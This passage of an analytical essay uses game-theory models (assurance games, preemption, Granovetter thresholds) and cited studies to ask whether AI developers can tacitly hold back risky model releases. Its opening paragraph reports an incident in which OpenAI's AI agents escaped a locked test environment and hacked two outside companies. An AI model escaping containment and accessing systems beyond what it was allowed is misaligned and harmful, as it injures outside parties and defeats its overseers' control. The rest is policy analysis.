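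One incident in 2026 suggests that developers may pause after causing harm, even when the direct victims are outsiders. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause training. But the agents were still in testing, so the pause did not require OpenAI to withhold a finished product while a rival sold one.

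### Harm that also reaches those who wait

The formula for T leaves the other payoffs at R = 4, P = 2 and S = 0. This is a simplification, because a harmful release can also hurt a developer that waited. Criminals might use the released model to attack that developer's computers, or a frightened public might turn against every AI company.

Suppose that each developer loses 2 if anyone releases, regardless of who or how many do. R stays at 4, T is 3, P falls to 0 and S falls to −2. The game is still an assurance game, and mutual release is now much worse than before. But a developer whose rival has released still gains 2 by releasing too, as it did without the harm, because it suffers the loss either way. This kind of fear therefore gives developers more reason to want restraint without giving them more reason to keep waiting after a rival releases.

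The result is different if every release adds new harm. If each release lowers both developers' payoffs by 1.5, then T is 3.5, P is −1 and S is −1.5. A developer whose rival has released gains only 0.5 by releasing too. If each release lowers their payoffs by more than 2, a developer does better to wait even after its rival has released, so its restraint is no longer tacit.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of the American research institute RAND, models two countries that both suffer harm if either one races to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The main example is the United States and China, and the paper assumes that governments guide what companies do. It defines AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work.

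Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one with less attention to risk. The country that reaches AGI first receives A, and the other receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c.

A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of coming first by 0.5 − x, so acceleration is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B) to it before counting the harm. If this gain is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma and both accelerate. If it is smaller, neither country gains by accelerating alone, so cooperation at the baseline is stable. Mutual acceleration is stable too, and the model does not determine which outcome they will reach.

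With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, for example, the gain is 2, so a cost of 1 is too small to prevent a race. With a cost of 3, each country gets 6 if both keep to the baseline and 3 if both accelerate. A country that accelerates alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 1, so it does better by staying at the baseline.

In this model, a country that accelerates incurs the loss even if the careful country reaches AGI first. If only a reckless winner could cause the disaster, a lone accelerator's expected loss would be (1 − x)c, which is 2.25 in the example, just above the gain of 2. Restraint would still be stable, but by a much smaller margin.

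The condition is also harder for a company to meet than for a country. An attack on American hospitals and banks harms the United States as a whole, but the company whose model made it possible bears only part of the loss and keeps all of its first-mover advantage. A government might therefore be in an assurance game with another government while the companies inside its borders are still in a prisoner's dilemma with one another.

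Abraham and colleagues also let the race last for many rounds. AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability p, and the countries earn ordinary returns until it does. If a country must commit to one pace for the whole race, and earns C per round when both are careful and F when it accelerates alone, restraint is stable if

((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Suppose that p is 0.9, the gain from accelerating is still 2, and a careful country gives up 0.5 in ordinary returns each round. The cost c must then exceed 6.5 to keep both countries careful, compared with 2 in the single round. An AI developer that loses sales every month it waits is in a similar position, because a disaster that is probably ten generations away has to be very frightening to outweigh those immediate losses.

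### How sure a developer must be that the others will wait

Fear makes waiting together stable, but a developer that waits while a rival releases still does badly. Let p now be the chance a developer gives to all its rivals waiting. It expects pR + (1 − p)S from waiting and pT + (1 − p)P from releasing, so waiting is at least as good if

p ≥ (P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

With T at 3 and the other payoffs unchanged, this is 2/(1 + 2), the two in three given earlier. The numerator is what the developer loses by waiting when others release, and R − T is what it loses by releasing when they all wait. In the RAND model, the formula reduces to the gain from accelerating divided by the harm. Restraint therefore requires near certainty that the other side will hold back if the harm is only slightly greater than the gain, but a one in ten chance is enough if the harm is ten times as great.

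Askell and colleagues derive their five conditions for cooperation from the same comparison of expected payoffs. Trust raises p, and the four conditions that concern payoffs lower the p that a developer needs to justify waiting. They add that trust and payoffs influence each other. A developer that sees its rival's fear of harm grow has more reason to expect the rival to wait, and so has more reason to wait itself. Conversely, a company that shows distrust gives its rivals a reason to distrust it.

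More rivals make the required confidence harder to reach. Suppose a developer will wait only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all its rivals will, and each rival independently waits with probability 0.9. With three rivals, the chance that all wait is 0.9³, or 0.73, which is enough. With four, it is 0.66, which is just too low.

| Number of rivals | Chance that all wait, if each waits with probability 90% | Probability needed for each rival |
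|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90.0% | 66.7% |
| **2** | 81.0% | 81.6% |
| **3** | 72.9% | 87.4% |
| **4** | 65.6% | 90.4% |
| **8** | 43.0% | 95.1% |

*The third column is the chance each rival must have of waiting for the developer to be two-thirds sure that all will wait.*

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have two rivals if they count only one another, and four if they include Meta and xAI. On these numbers, the group of three can sustain restraint but the group of five cannot, even though each of the five is 90 percent reliable.

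Fear of harm sustains restraint better when it comes from one public event than when each company forms an equally strong fear by itself. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance of a scare that makes every developer wait, and that without a scare each independently waits with probability one half. Each developer is then 90 percent likely to wait, and the chance that all four of its rivals wait is 81 percent. If each were 90 percent likely to wait but decided independently, that chance would be 66 percent.

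A single developer that everyone knows to be unafraid can end this restraint. Because it bears no harm that it cares about, its T is still 5, and it releases whatever the others do. The others then know that not everyone will wait, so they release too, though each would have waited if all the developers were afraid. Restraint can also fail if developers only suspect that a rival is unafraid. If a developer is 95 percent sure that each of three rivals will wait but only 75 percent sure of the fourth, the chance that all four wait is 64 percent, and it releases.

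Restraint could survive an unafraid developer that is far behind, because its release may do little to reduce what the others gain by waiting. If waiting is still worth 3 to them, say, and releasing would be worth 2, they will keep waiting. They may also be so afraid of adding to the harm that they wait regardless. But a company that doubts the danger and is close to the frontier is a serious problem. Askell and colleagues note that a careful company then expects the doubter to exploit its restraint, and also expects more harm if the doubter gets ahead.

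Fear of a rival can therefore work against restraint. If a developer thinks a competitor's victory would be a catastrophe, being the only one to wait becomes a much worse outcome for it. Lowering S from 0 to −4 in the example raises the required confidence from 67 to 86 percent. In the extreme case that Askell and colleagues describe, a company may release a system that it considers worse than no system because it thinks the rival's would be worse still.

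### How long to wait

Two developers may both want to wait but disagree about how long. *The Oracle's Gambit* offers a head-start model for calculating how long to wait. There, a single developer first commits to a window in which only defenders have its new model, while attackers use the previous generation. The developer chooses the window that maximizes the benefit to defenders minus the losses from delay.

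When attackers and defenders competed over two software flaws, the best head start for defenders before the public release of Mythos Preview was 24 weekly rounds, or about 168 days. This raised defenders' welfare by 3.48 compared with immediate public release, where 1 is the damage attackers do in a week by exploiting an unrepaired flaw. The delay cost the developer 0.05 a week, or 1.2 in total. With one flaw, the median best head start was 12 weeks. The cost of delay is an assumption, because no public data exist on it, so the case for some head start is much stronger than the case for 168 days.

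The calculation also assumes an unusually conscientious developer, one that counts every loss to defenders as its own (s = 1). If the developer counted only a share s of those losses, the 24-week window would beat immediate release only if 3.48s exceeded 1.2, which means s would have to be above about 0.34. A developer below that threshold might still choose a shorter window.

The paper models a single developer and leaves competition between developers to future work. The head start exists only because attackers cannot get an equally good AI model elsewhere. Suppose a second developer releases a comparable model after ten weeks. Attackers then have what they need, and the first developer protects nobody by waiting the remaining fourteen weeks. It does best to release in week ten as well.

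The length of the head start is therefore the shortest wait that any comparable developer chooses. Any wait from zero to 24 weeks is an equilibrium if all the developers adopt it, assuming that the added protection from each of those weeks outweighs the loss from delay and that there is no gain from being first. No developer then benefits from waiting longer than the others or releasing before them. Fear of harm rules out very few of these waits, so the developers need another way to settle on the same one without discussing it.

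### Common knowledge and focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling studied both halves of this problem in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but that shared preference is not enough to ensure a peaceful ending. The householder may shoot because he thinks the burglar is about to, and the burglar may be about to only because he expects the householder to shoot.

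They would need what game theorists call common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Without it, restraint can fail even when two developers are both afraid of their models and each knows the other is afraid. Suppose the first sees a 40 percent chance that the second wrongly believes the first to be reckless. If the second believes that, it will release, so the first puts the chance of its rival waiting at no more than 60 percent. That is below the two-in-three chance it needs in order to wait, so it releases.

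Abraham and colleagues therefore argue that countries can cooperate only if they can establish common knowledge of the risks and verify each other's commitments. Public statements can help create common knowledge, because each company hears them and knows that the others have too. The statements AI executives made in September 2026 may be one source of it. Altman had already told reporters in July that OpenAI had helped shape the language of the employees' petition for an international framework, and that pacing was "in everyone's interest".

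A company without any fear would make the same statements. It gets 5 by releasing while the others wait and only 2 if they release as well, so it gains by persuading them that it will hold back. A speech makes it common knowledge only that the company claims to be afraid. Costly actions are better evidence. In its summary of the work by Askell and colleagues, OpenAI suggested that companies build trust by being more open about the resources they invest in safety and by working together on acceptable safety benchmarks.

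Common knowledge of the danger still leaves the choice of date open. Schelling studied this kind of choice in his best-known experiment, in which he asked people in New Haven, Connecticut, where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if the two could not communicate. Most chose the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each person could expect the other to think of noon, even though it is no better a time to meet than half past eleven.

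Schelling applied the idea to limits in war. He argued that a ban on all poison gas is easier to settle on without talking than a rule permitting some, because the two sides would then have to agree on how much, where and against whom. Once an army has used a little gas, there is no obvious place to stop. A good focal point for AI releases would need to be just as simple, so that every developer could tell where the line is and whether a rival has crossed it.

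### Possible focal points for release dates

Developers could follow a rule of releasing only models that are no better than the best one already available. Everyone can see which models are on sale, and the companies would not have to agree on what is dangerous. Those behind the leader could keep selling improved products, which would make the rule easy for them to accept.

They might not agree on which models comply, though. A new model may equal the best one at writing code and surpass it at hacking, so whether it complies depends on which capability is tested. It is also unclear whether a model that a company has given only to selected partners counts as public. The US government's rules for reviewing models before release have a similar problem. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), they cover closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose national security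 risks, but do not clearly define state-of-the-art.

Small errors would also accumulate. If each new release were 2 percent better than the last and rivals matched it, the limit would be 22 percent higher after ten releases, with every developer believing it had kept to the rule. The rule also puts the entire burden on whichever company is ahead. The leader could release nothing better than what it already sells while the others caught up. It would have the strongest reason to break the rule and, with the best unreleased model, the greatest ability to do so.

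The companies could instead wait whenever a model reaches a danger level defined in a published safety framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have one. A named level such as OpenAI's "critical" sounds like a bright line, and it is tied to the harm the companies are supposed to fear.

But each company writes its own levels and applies them to its own models. A rival might give the same hacking ability a different name or a lower rating, and would have a commercial reason to do so. Askell and colleagues observed in 2019 that companies and regulators had very limited means of measuring the harm a system might do, so even honest experts might disagree about it. *The Oracle's Gambit* also points out that these frameworks govern whether a company may deploy a model, but not when. Two developers could agree that a model exceeds a threshold and still have no guidance on how long to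 withhold it.

Developers would more easily agree on the meaning of an outside test with a yes-or-no result. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish, and other developers could understand that result without adopting Anthropic's terminology. But after the first few models have passed such a test, the next developer learns nothing when its own model passes too.

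On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary review of the most capable AI models. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directed officials to design a framework within 60 days. Developers can ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model". If it is, they can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the government helps choose.

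BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. The order's 30 days could still be a focal point, because developers only have to expect one another to notice the number, and an order signed by the president is hard to miss.

The order's wording is a more serious obstacle. The government gets access to a model for at most thirty days, so a company could hand one over for three days and still be within the framework. The period also ends when trusted partners receive the model. The developer then decides how long the public must wait, and it is this wait that would give defenders their head start. A company can also skip the review, because the order rules out any mandatory licence for releasing a model.

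Developers also cannot easily tell which models the order covers. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold using a classified testing process, and officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate". Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether the order would cover models they were developing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for having the same official set the standard and judge models against it, with no outside check.

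The rest of the framework is hardly more visible. On 4 August, several large technology companies reviewed a draft in Washington, and Forlini (2026) reported that only a select group of potential participants would know the details. The companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026), but much of the industry still did not know which models it covered or who the trusted partners were. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. It also excludes open models, so it gives no date to the developers whose releases are the hardest to reverse.

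The companies that attended the meeting may have a common understanding of the rules, which is more than either of the other focal points offers. But a company can know the rules without knowing how the government has classified a rival's model. If Google releases a model without an apparent pause, Anthropic cannot tell whether Google skipped the review, finished it in a few days or had a model below the threshold. The government could remove much of this doubt by announcing when each review begins and ends. The announcements would reveal which models the government considers dangerous, but they would not have to disclose the tests or the threshold.

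## The case that releasing first pays too well

Even if every developer treated the end of a government review as the date to wait for, each would still weigh what it could gain by releasing a day early. Pessimists about restraint think this gain is usually too large for restraint to hold. They argue that a developer that releases first wins customers whom rivals won't win back by retaliating, while one that waits risks coming second in a contest where second place is worth little.

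### A lead that retaliation does not remove

The trigger strategy deters a breach by returning everyone to P. But the defector may keep part of what it won. Its new customers build products around its model, and their payments buy chips for the next one. Suppose it therefore earns D in every later generation instead of P. Restraint then holds only if

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − D)

The table applies this to the usual payoffs, with R at 4 and T at 5.

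| Defector's payoff in each later generation (D) | Smallest δ that sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| **2 (no lasting lead)** | 0.33 |
| **3** | 0.50 |
| **3.5** | 0.67 |
| **3.9** | 0.91 |
| **4 or more** | None |

Once D reaches R, the defector does at least as well in the race as it did under restraint, so the prospect of a race no longer deters it. If D is above R, patience makes defection more attractive, because a patient developer puts more weight on a permanent lead.

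This argument depends heavily on the lead being permanent. Suppose D starts at 4.5, above R, but the part of it that exceeds P shrinks by a constant proportion each generation. A developer with a δ of 0.9 then keeps waiting unless the lead retains more than about 96 percent of its value each generation. With a δ of 0.7, the limit is about 75 percent. Only an impatient developer, with a δ of 0.5, would release for a lead that vanished after one generation.

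A developer can use its best model to build the next one without releasing it, as Patel noted, so a lead in research is no reason to release early. The pessimists' argument therefore depends on a lead that comes from customers, revenue or reputation.

### Preemption games

Customers can also upset restraint over the release date within a single generation. Economists study this with preemption games. *Preemption Games with Private Information* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2011) describes one of the earliest examples, a duel between two people whose aim improves with time. Each would prefer to wait for a surer shot, but the other may fire first.

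Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, analysed two firms that can each adopt a technology. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, lays out their reasoning. The cost of adopting falls over time, so early on each firm does better by letting the other adopt first and following later. After a certain date each does better by leading, and the leader's payoff keeps rising until it peaks.

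A firm that was sure of being first would adopt at the peak. But if each firm expects the other to adopt then, each gains by adopting a day earlier, and the other can respond by adopting a day before that. The date keeps getting earlier until leading is worth exactly as much as following. One firm adopts then, and the other waits until the best date for a follower. Both get the same payoff, which is the "rent equalization" of the title, and neither gains from having been willing to wait.

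### Qi's model of AI release dates

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) applies this to two AI companies that start work at the same time and choose only when to release. A model's quality rises with development time, fast at first and then more slowly, towards a maximum. A better model does less harm. The first company to release takes a share α of the market, between one half and all of it, and the second gets 1 − α. (In the earlier formula for T, α was an amount of money.) If they release together, they get half each. Profits lose value at a rate r while a company waits, and neither company counts the harm to others as a cost.

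In Qi's worked example, quality at time t is 1 − e^(−γt), where γ is the speed of improvement. A company that leads at time t earns

α × e^(−rt) × (1 − e^(−γt))

The follower has nobody left to beat, so it releases when further improvement stops being worth the delay, which is at

t = (1/γ) × ln((γ + r)/r)

Qi sets α at 0.7, γ at 1 and r at 0.1. The follower then releases at 2.40, when its model is at 91 percent of the maximum quality, and earns about 0.21. A leader earns the same by releasing at 0.38, when its model is at only 32 percent. Leading becomes better than following at that date, so the first release comes then. The units are arbitrary, so only the comparison between dates is meaningful.

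A company without rivals would release at 2.40, and Qi calculates that the best date for society is 2.64. Rivalry therefore accounts for about 90 percent of the gap between 0.38 and 2.64, and the companies' indifference to harm accounts for the rest. If harm counted ten times as much, the best date for society would be 3.29 and rivalry's share would fall to about 70 percent.

Qi gives the dates in the first and last rows below. The others follow from the same formulas.

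| Developers | First releaser's share (α) | Date of first release | Quality at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | 0.70 | 0.38 | 32% |
| **2** | 0.55 | 1.05 | 65% |
| **2** | 0.51 | 1.67 | 81% |
| **3** | 0.70 | 0.17 | 16% |
| **1** | No rival | 2.40 | 91% |

Even a 51 to 49 split brings the first release forward from 2.40 to 1.67. A company loses almost nothing by releasing slightly before its best date, so a tiny prize for going first is enough to make it release earlier. Its rival then has the same reason to release earlier still.

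The effect of a third developer is less certain. Qi assumes that the leader keeps its 70 percent share however many rivals it has, which leaves two followers with 15 percent each. The date of the first release depends only on the ratio of a follower's share to the leader's, and this assumption halves that ratio. If the newcomer instead took customers from both companies in proportion to their shares, the ratio would stay at three to seven and the first release would stay at 0.38.

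### Problems with the model

Qi concludes that both companies release at 0.38. But in the example, each would then earn only half of the market's value at that date, or about 0.15, while either could get 0.21 by waiting until 2.40, so releasing together is not an equilibrium. Steg makes the same point about Fudenberg and Tirole's firms, for which adopting simultaneously at that stage is the worst outcome. One company should release first and the other later, with each equally likely to lead. In the corrected result, the first release is still rushed, but the public gets one unfinished model early instead of two. The correction also contradicts Qi's prediction that rival releases will cluster, because the second release now comes long after the first.

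Qi assumes that a better AI model is a safer one. This suits a chatbot that makes things up, but the worry about Mythos Preview was the reverse, that it was too capable. The assumption affects which release date is best for society and how Qi ranks policies, but not when companies release in Qi's model, because harm doesn't enter their profits.

Qi's model is also hard to apply to restraint. In it, a company's only private reason to wait is that its product is still improving. A company with no rivals would immediately release a finished product that was no longer improving. The model therefore describes companies rushing unfinished work better than it describes two developers holding back AI models that are ready.

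Qi also finds that if each company voluntarily announces a minimum release date and the commitments are credible, both can wait until 2.40. Without credibility, they ignore the announcements and the first release comes at 0.38, as before. Qi defines a credible commitment as one whose breach others can observe and which triggers a punishment, but then models the companies as unable to release before the date they announced. The result doesn't show that restraint can last, because it assumes the credibility that skeptics doubt.

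Repeating the game could sustain restraint. Suppose two companies play Qi's game afresh with every generation of models and follow the trigger strategy. Waiting together until 2.40 earns each of them 0.36. A company that releases just before its rival gets 0.50, but after a breach both fall back to 0.21 in each later generation. The smallest δ that sustains the wait is then one half for every value of α, because a larger share for the first releaser increases the gain from a breach and the loss that follows in the same proportion. Qi expects a smaller α to make cooperation easier, but with this punishment it makes no difference. With n equal developers the minimum δ is (n − 1)/n, the same as in the winner-take-all market described earlier.

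So a first-mover advantage that resets with each generation, however large, is not enough to end restraint among patient developers. The pessimists need the advantage to carry over from one generation to the next, which brings back D. The reasons Qi gives for expecting a first-mover advantage are that software developers settle on one company's tools, switching is costly and reputations stick. None of these would obviously disappear when the next model came out.

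### Shared danger and the fear of coming second

In Qi's basic model, neither company worries about the danger of its own product. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) adds the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both companies equally, and argues that this risk would not slow them down.

Let v be the value of the whole prize multiplied by the chance that the deployed system proves safe, I the cost of deploying it, and k each company's expected loss from a catastrophe. The leader gets αv − k − I. The follower gets (1 − α)v − k, because a catastrophe caused by the leader hits it just as hard. A company deciding whether to lead or follow compares the two, and k cancels. It prefers to lead if

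(2α − 1)v > I

With α at 0.9 and I at 20, that happens once v passes 25. But if k is 200, leading is not worthwhile until v reaches about 244. Between those values, companies deploy a system even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region", and it widens as the catastrophe gets worse. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates both thresholds for a larger number of participants. Again, the severity of the catastrophe affects the threshold at which deployment is worthwhile but not the one at which it happens. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

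This is compatible with the argument that shared fear sustains restraint. At a v of 100, Tan's leader expects to lose 130 and the follower 190, so leading is better than following, but neither loses anything if neither deploys. The cost of catastrophe therefore drops out of the decision only for a company that is certain its rival will deploy. Tan accepts this, and says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas in a race already under way the opponent's acceleration is the default.

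The answer changes if a company thinks its rival might hold back for as long as it does. If the company gives this a probability p, it expects to lose 190 × (1 − p) by waiting, so waiting beats leading when p is above about 32 percent. If k rises from 200 to 1,000, a p of about 6 percent is enough. A worse catastrophe then makes restraint easier, the opposite of Tan's result. The two views differ more on whether a rival's release is inevitable than on how much companies fear a catastrophe, and a company can overestimate or underestimate the chance that its rival will wait.

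Tan proposes two remedies that act on the terms that don't cancel: a liability that only the company that deploys must pay, and a scheme that gives the loser more of the prize. In Qi's example, liability alone doesn't delay the first release enough. Even a charge equal to the full social harm moves it only from 0.38 to 0.78, far short of 2.64, because the first company still gets the larger share.

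In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the pressure comes from the prize. In the model, three companies each choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. Each weighs the gain from arriving early against its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The model covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A shared rule on research would stretch it to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1 percent.

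Removing the contest for commercial leadership closes more than 90 percent of that difference in risk. This figure assumes the contest is removed before each company is made to bear all the danger it creates. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the difference, or 44 percent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. When only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down part of the way, so its restraint achieves much less than the common rule. Gan also finds that the safety audits in the White House agreement would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speed.

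These numbers are illustrations, and one of them partly follows from an assumption. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half of their computing power on research, and then sets the strength of the contest at whatever level produces that figure. Discounting and the neglected danger can justify only a small part of that speed, so the rest is attributed to the contest. If real companies hurry for another reason, such as believing the danger is much smaller, that speed would also be attributed to the prize. The calculation is also about research, and a company could slow its research and still release each model the day it was ready.

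### Not knowing how close a rival is

Hopenhayn and Squintani found that a firm fears being second less when its rivals work in secret. In their model, two firms pay to stay in a race while their innovations improve at random moments and by random amounts. Either can end the race at any time by patenting what it has. Each firm knows its own progress but knows only that the other has not yet patented.

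In equilibrium, a firm patents once its innovation is better than a certain threshold, and that threshold falls over time. The longer the rival stays quiet, the more likely it is to have something nearly good enough, so the firm settles for less. If both firms can see each other's progress, a firm that sees its rival approaching the threshold will patent just before the rival gets there. The rival knows this and will patent sooner, so the threshold drops immediately to the level that the firms would approach only after a very long time under secrecy. Hopenhayn and Squintani conclude that secrecy slows disclosure, because a firm that can't tell whether its rival is close has less reason to patent early.

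Competition leaves the firms worse off even under secrecy. When each firm's payoff depends only on its own progress, both stop earlier than they would as partners sharing the profits.

This has two consequences for AI companies. First, news that a rival has a finished model could bring releases forward, and Mills's report about the unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI gave each company that news about the other. Second, a developer that has waited six months alongside a quiet rival should be more worried about being beaten than it was after one month, so tacit restraint may become more fragile the longer it lasts.

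Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems to contradict this, because hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in its model. The two models differ in what secrecy conceals. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's race, rivals have no understanding to break, and secrecy conceals how tempted each is to move first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, secrecy conceals that a rival is already moving faster than the understanding allows. A developer can secretly break a limit on training, but it cannot secretly break an understanding to delay release, because releases are public. Openness about unfinished models might therefore help companies that are trying to slow research and hurt companies that are trying only to hold back releases.

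The size of the gap between rivals also matters. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* finds that revealing capabilities makes rivals compete less if they discover a wide gap between them, and harder if they discover that they are close. American developers that often release within weeks of one another are more likely to discover that they are close, and so to compete harder.

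Learning quickly that a rival has stopped can hurt even developers that want to stop. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, assumes that each firm learns only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough, a firm that stops gets no prompt response, and racing forever becomes an equilibrium. Shorter delays remove that problem but tempt each firm to wait until it is sure the other has stopped before stopping itself. At middling levels of trust, this temptation can destroy an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once, until detection becomes so fast that a firm gains almost nothing by stopping second.

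### How one release can tip the others

With more than two developers, one release need not end restraint. Whether it does depends on how many releases each of the others will tolerate before following. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, called this kind of limit a threshold and used riots to explain it. A person's threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before joining becomes worth more to that person than staying out. Some people will break a window when nobody else has, some will join once a few others have, and some will join only when nearly everyone is rioting.

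Suppose each of five developers gets a payoff of 4 from waiting, minus 1 for every rival that has already released and taken some of its customers. Their payoffs from releasing vary with how much they need the revenue and how much they fear the consequences.

| Developer | Payoff from releasing | Rivals' releases needed before it follows |
|---|---|---|
| **First** | 4.5 | 0 |
| **Second** | 3.5 | 1 |
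| **Third** | 2.5 | 2 |
| **Fourth** | 1.5 | 3 |
| **Fifth** | 0.5 | 4 |

The first developer releases even though no one else has, because releasing earns it 4.5 and waiting earns it 4. The second can now earn only 3 by waiting, so it releases too. The value of waiting then falls to 2 for the third developer, 1 for the fourth and 0 for the fifth, and each of them also releases. Four of the five would have waited if everyone else had.

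Now suppose that a pending lawsuit lowers the second developer's payoff from releasing to 2.9. It still earns 3 by waiting after the first release, so it would release only after two others had. No other developer will release after only one either, so the chain stops and four of the five keep holding back.

In Granovetter's example, each of 100 people in a square will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. These thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, so everyone ends up rioting. If the person with a threshold of 1 instead had a threshold of 2, only one person would riot. Newspapers would describe a mob in the first case and a lone troublemaker in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical. The pace of AI releases is similarly poor evidence of how cautious or reckless most developers are, because one small change may be enough to turn a quiet season into a rush.

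The group of four is not very stable. If any member releases for an unrelated reason, such as a cash shortage or the theft of its model's weights, two models are out. Whichever of the second and third developers have not already released then follow, and so do the rest.

This also explains why a single defector can end everyone's restraint in some settings but not in others. The fearful developers in the previous section needed every rival to wait, so each had a threshold of 1 and the first release triggered all the others at once. Real thresholds presumably vary, and releases don't all count equally. A weak model from a company far behind takes few customers, while an open-weight model close to the frontier might do as much damage as two ordinary releases.

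Granovetter's rioters react only to what they have seen, but AI companies can look ahead, which makes the first case worse. If the third developer can see two releases coming, and the earliest releases win the most customers, it has no reason to wait for them. Restraint may then start to break down before anyone has defected.

### When being first is worth little

Optimists reply that the argument assumes a large advantage from releasing first. Where customers can switch models by changing a line of code or opening another website, α is close to one half and a company loses little by waiting. In Qi's model, a company that breaks a shared wait at the last moment raises its profit by 40 percent if α is 0.7, but by only 10 percent if α is 0.55. At 0.55, a loss of reputation or a legal risk worth a tenth of the profit is enough to cancel that gain. The company left waiting also loses only a tenth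 of its profit, so it can much more easily survive misjudging its rival's intentions.

How long the advantage lasts matters as much as its size. In Qi's model, the follower never recovers its lost share, even if it releases the day after the leader. Suppose a market is worth 1 a month for two years, and the first developer to release gets 70 percent of it instead of half. If customers never move, being first is worth an extra 4.8. If the rival releases a month later and customers then divide evenly, being first is worth only an extra 0.2. If two developers would each gain 1 by waiting together, they would release early in the first case and wait in the second.

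Fudenberg and Tirole found an exception to their own result. If the gain from preemption is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms adopt together at a late date that is better for both. Hendricks (1992), in *Reputations in the adoption of a new technology*, observes that this is likely when a firm's best response to a rival's adoption is to follow without a long delay. Developers with finished but unreleased models are in that position, since each could respond to a rival's release within days. Restraint may therefore hold better for finished models than for models still in training, where a company whose rival releases first may need months to catch up. The early race is still an equilibrium too, so restraint would depend on the developers expecting the later, better one.

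Hendricks goes further and argues that firms can delay even when the gain from preemption is large, provided that each has some doubt about whether the other wants to lead. In this model, a rival may be an innovator, which is able to go first, or an imitator, which can only follow. An innovator that holds back looks more and more like an imitator. Its rival then sees less need to hurry, so holding back is worthwhile for both. Between the date when leading first becomes as good as following and the leader's ideal date, they wait for a fraction of the time equal to

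q^(1 − b/a)

where q is the probability that a rival is an imitator, and a and b are the speeds at which the leader's and the follower's payoffs rise. With a q of 5 percent, they wait for 22 percent of that period if the follower's payoff rises half as fast as the leader's, and for 55 percent if it rises four-fifths as fast. After that, each releases at a random moment until one has gone first. A small doubt buys a delay, though not usually the whole delay that the companies would like.

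People playing for money behave more like Hendricks' firms than like players who rush to preempt their rivals. Hendricks cites an experiment by the economists McKelvey and Palfrey with the centipede game, in which two players take turns either to let a shared prize grow or to take the larger part and end the game. Theory predicts that the first player will take the larger part immediately, but that happened in only 37 of 662 games. The results fitted a model in which players thought there was a small chance that their opponent was an altruist. A company with professional strategists and billions of dollars at stake might be less trusting than players in a laboratory, and it may know its rivals well enough to rule out that they are altruists.

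Competition from open models may also reduce the gain from releasing first. Qi considers a slower company that publishes its AI model for anyone to use, which makes it easier for customers to switch and lowers α for later releases. But the leader foresees this and releases sooner to profit while it can. In Qi's model, a larger first-mover advantage also leads companies to open a limited release to everyone sooner.

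The optimists' reply is weakest where customers can't easily switch developers. Qi expects developers to release earlier in the market for business software, where customers have built a developer's model into their own systems, than in the one for consumer chatbots. Business customers are also the main buyers of tools for writing code and finding security flaws, so the pressure to release first may be strongest for the models that developers have most reason to hold back.

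## The case that restraint serves the companies

If releasing first is as profitable as the pessimists think, a company that holds back a finished model may have reasons that have little to do with danger. Some skeptics think the companies that delayed models in 2026 had ordinary commercial reasons. Others think the companies wanted something from Washington, either rules that would burden smaller rivals or permission to coordinate. If the companies were waiting for one another, they may have a legal problem.

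### Ordinary reasons to wait

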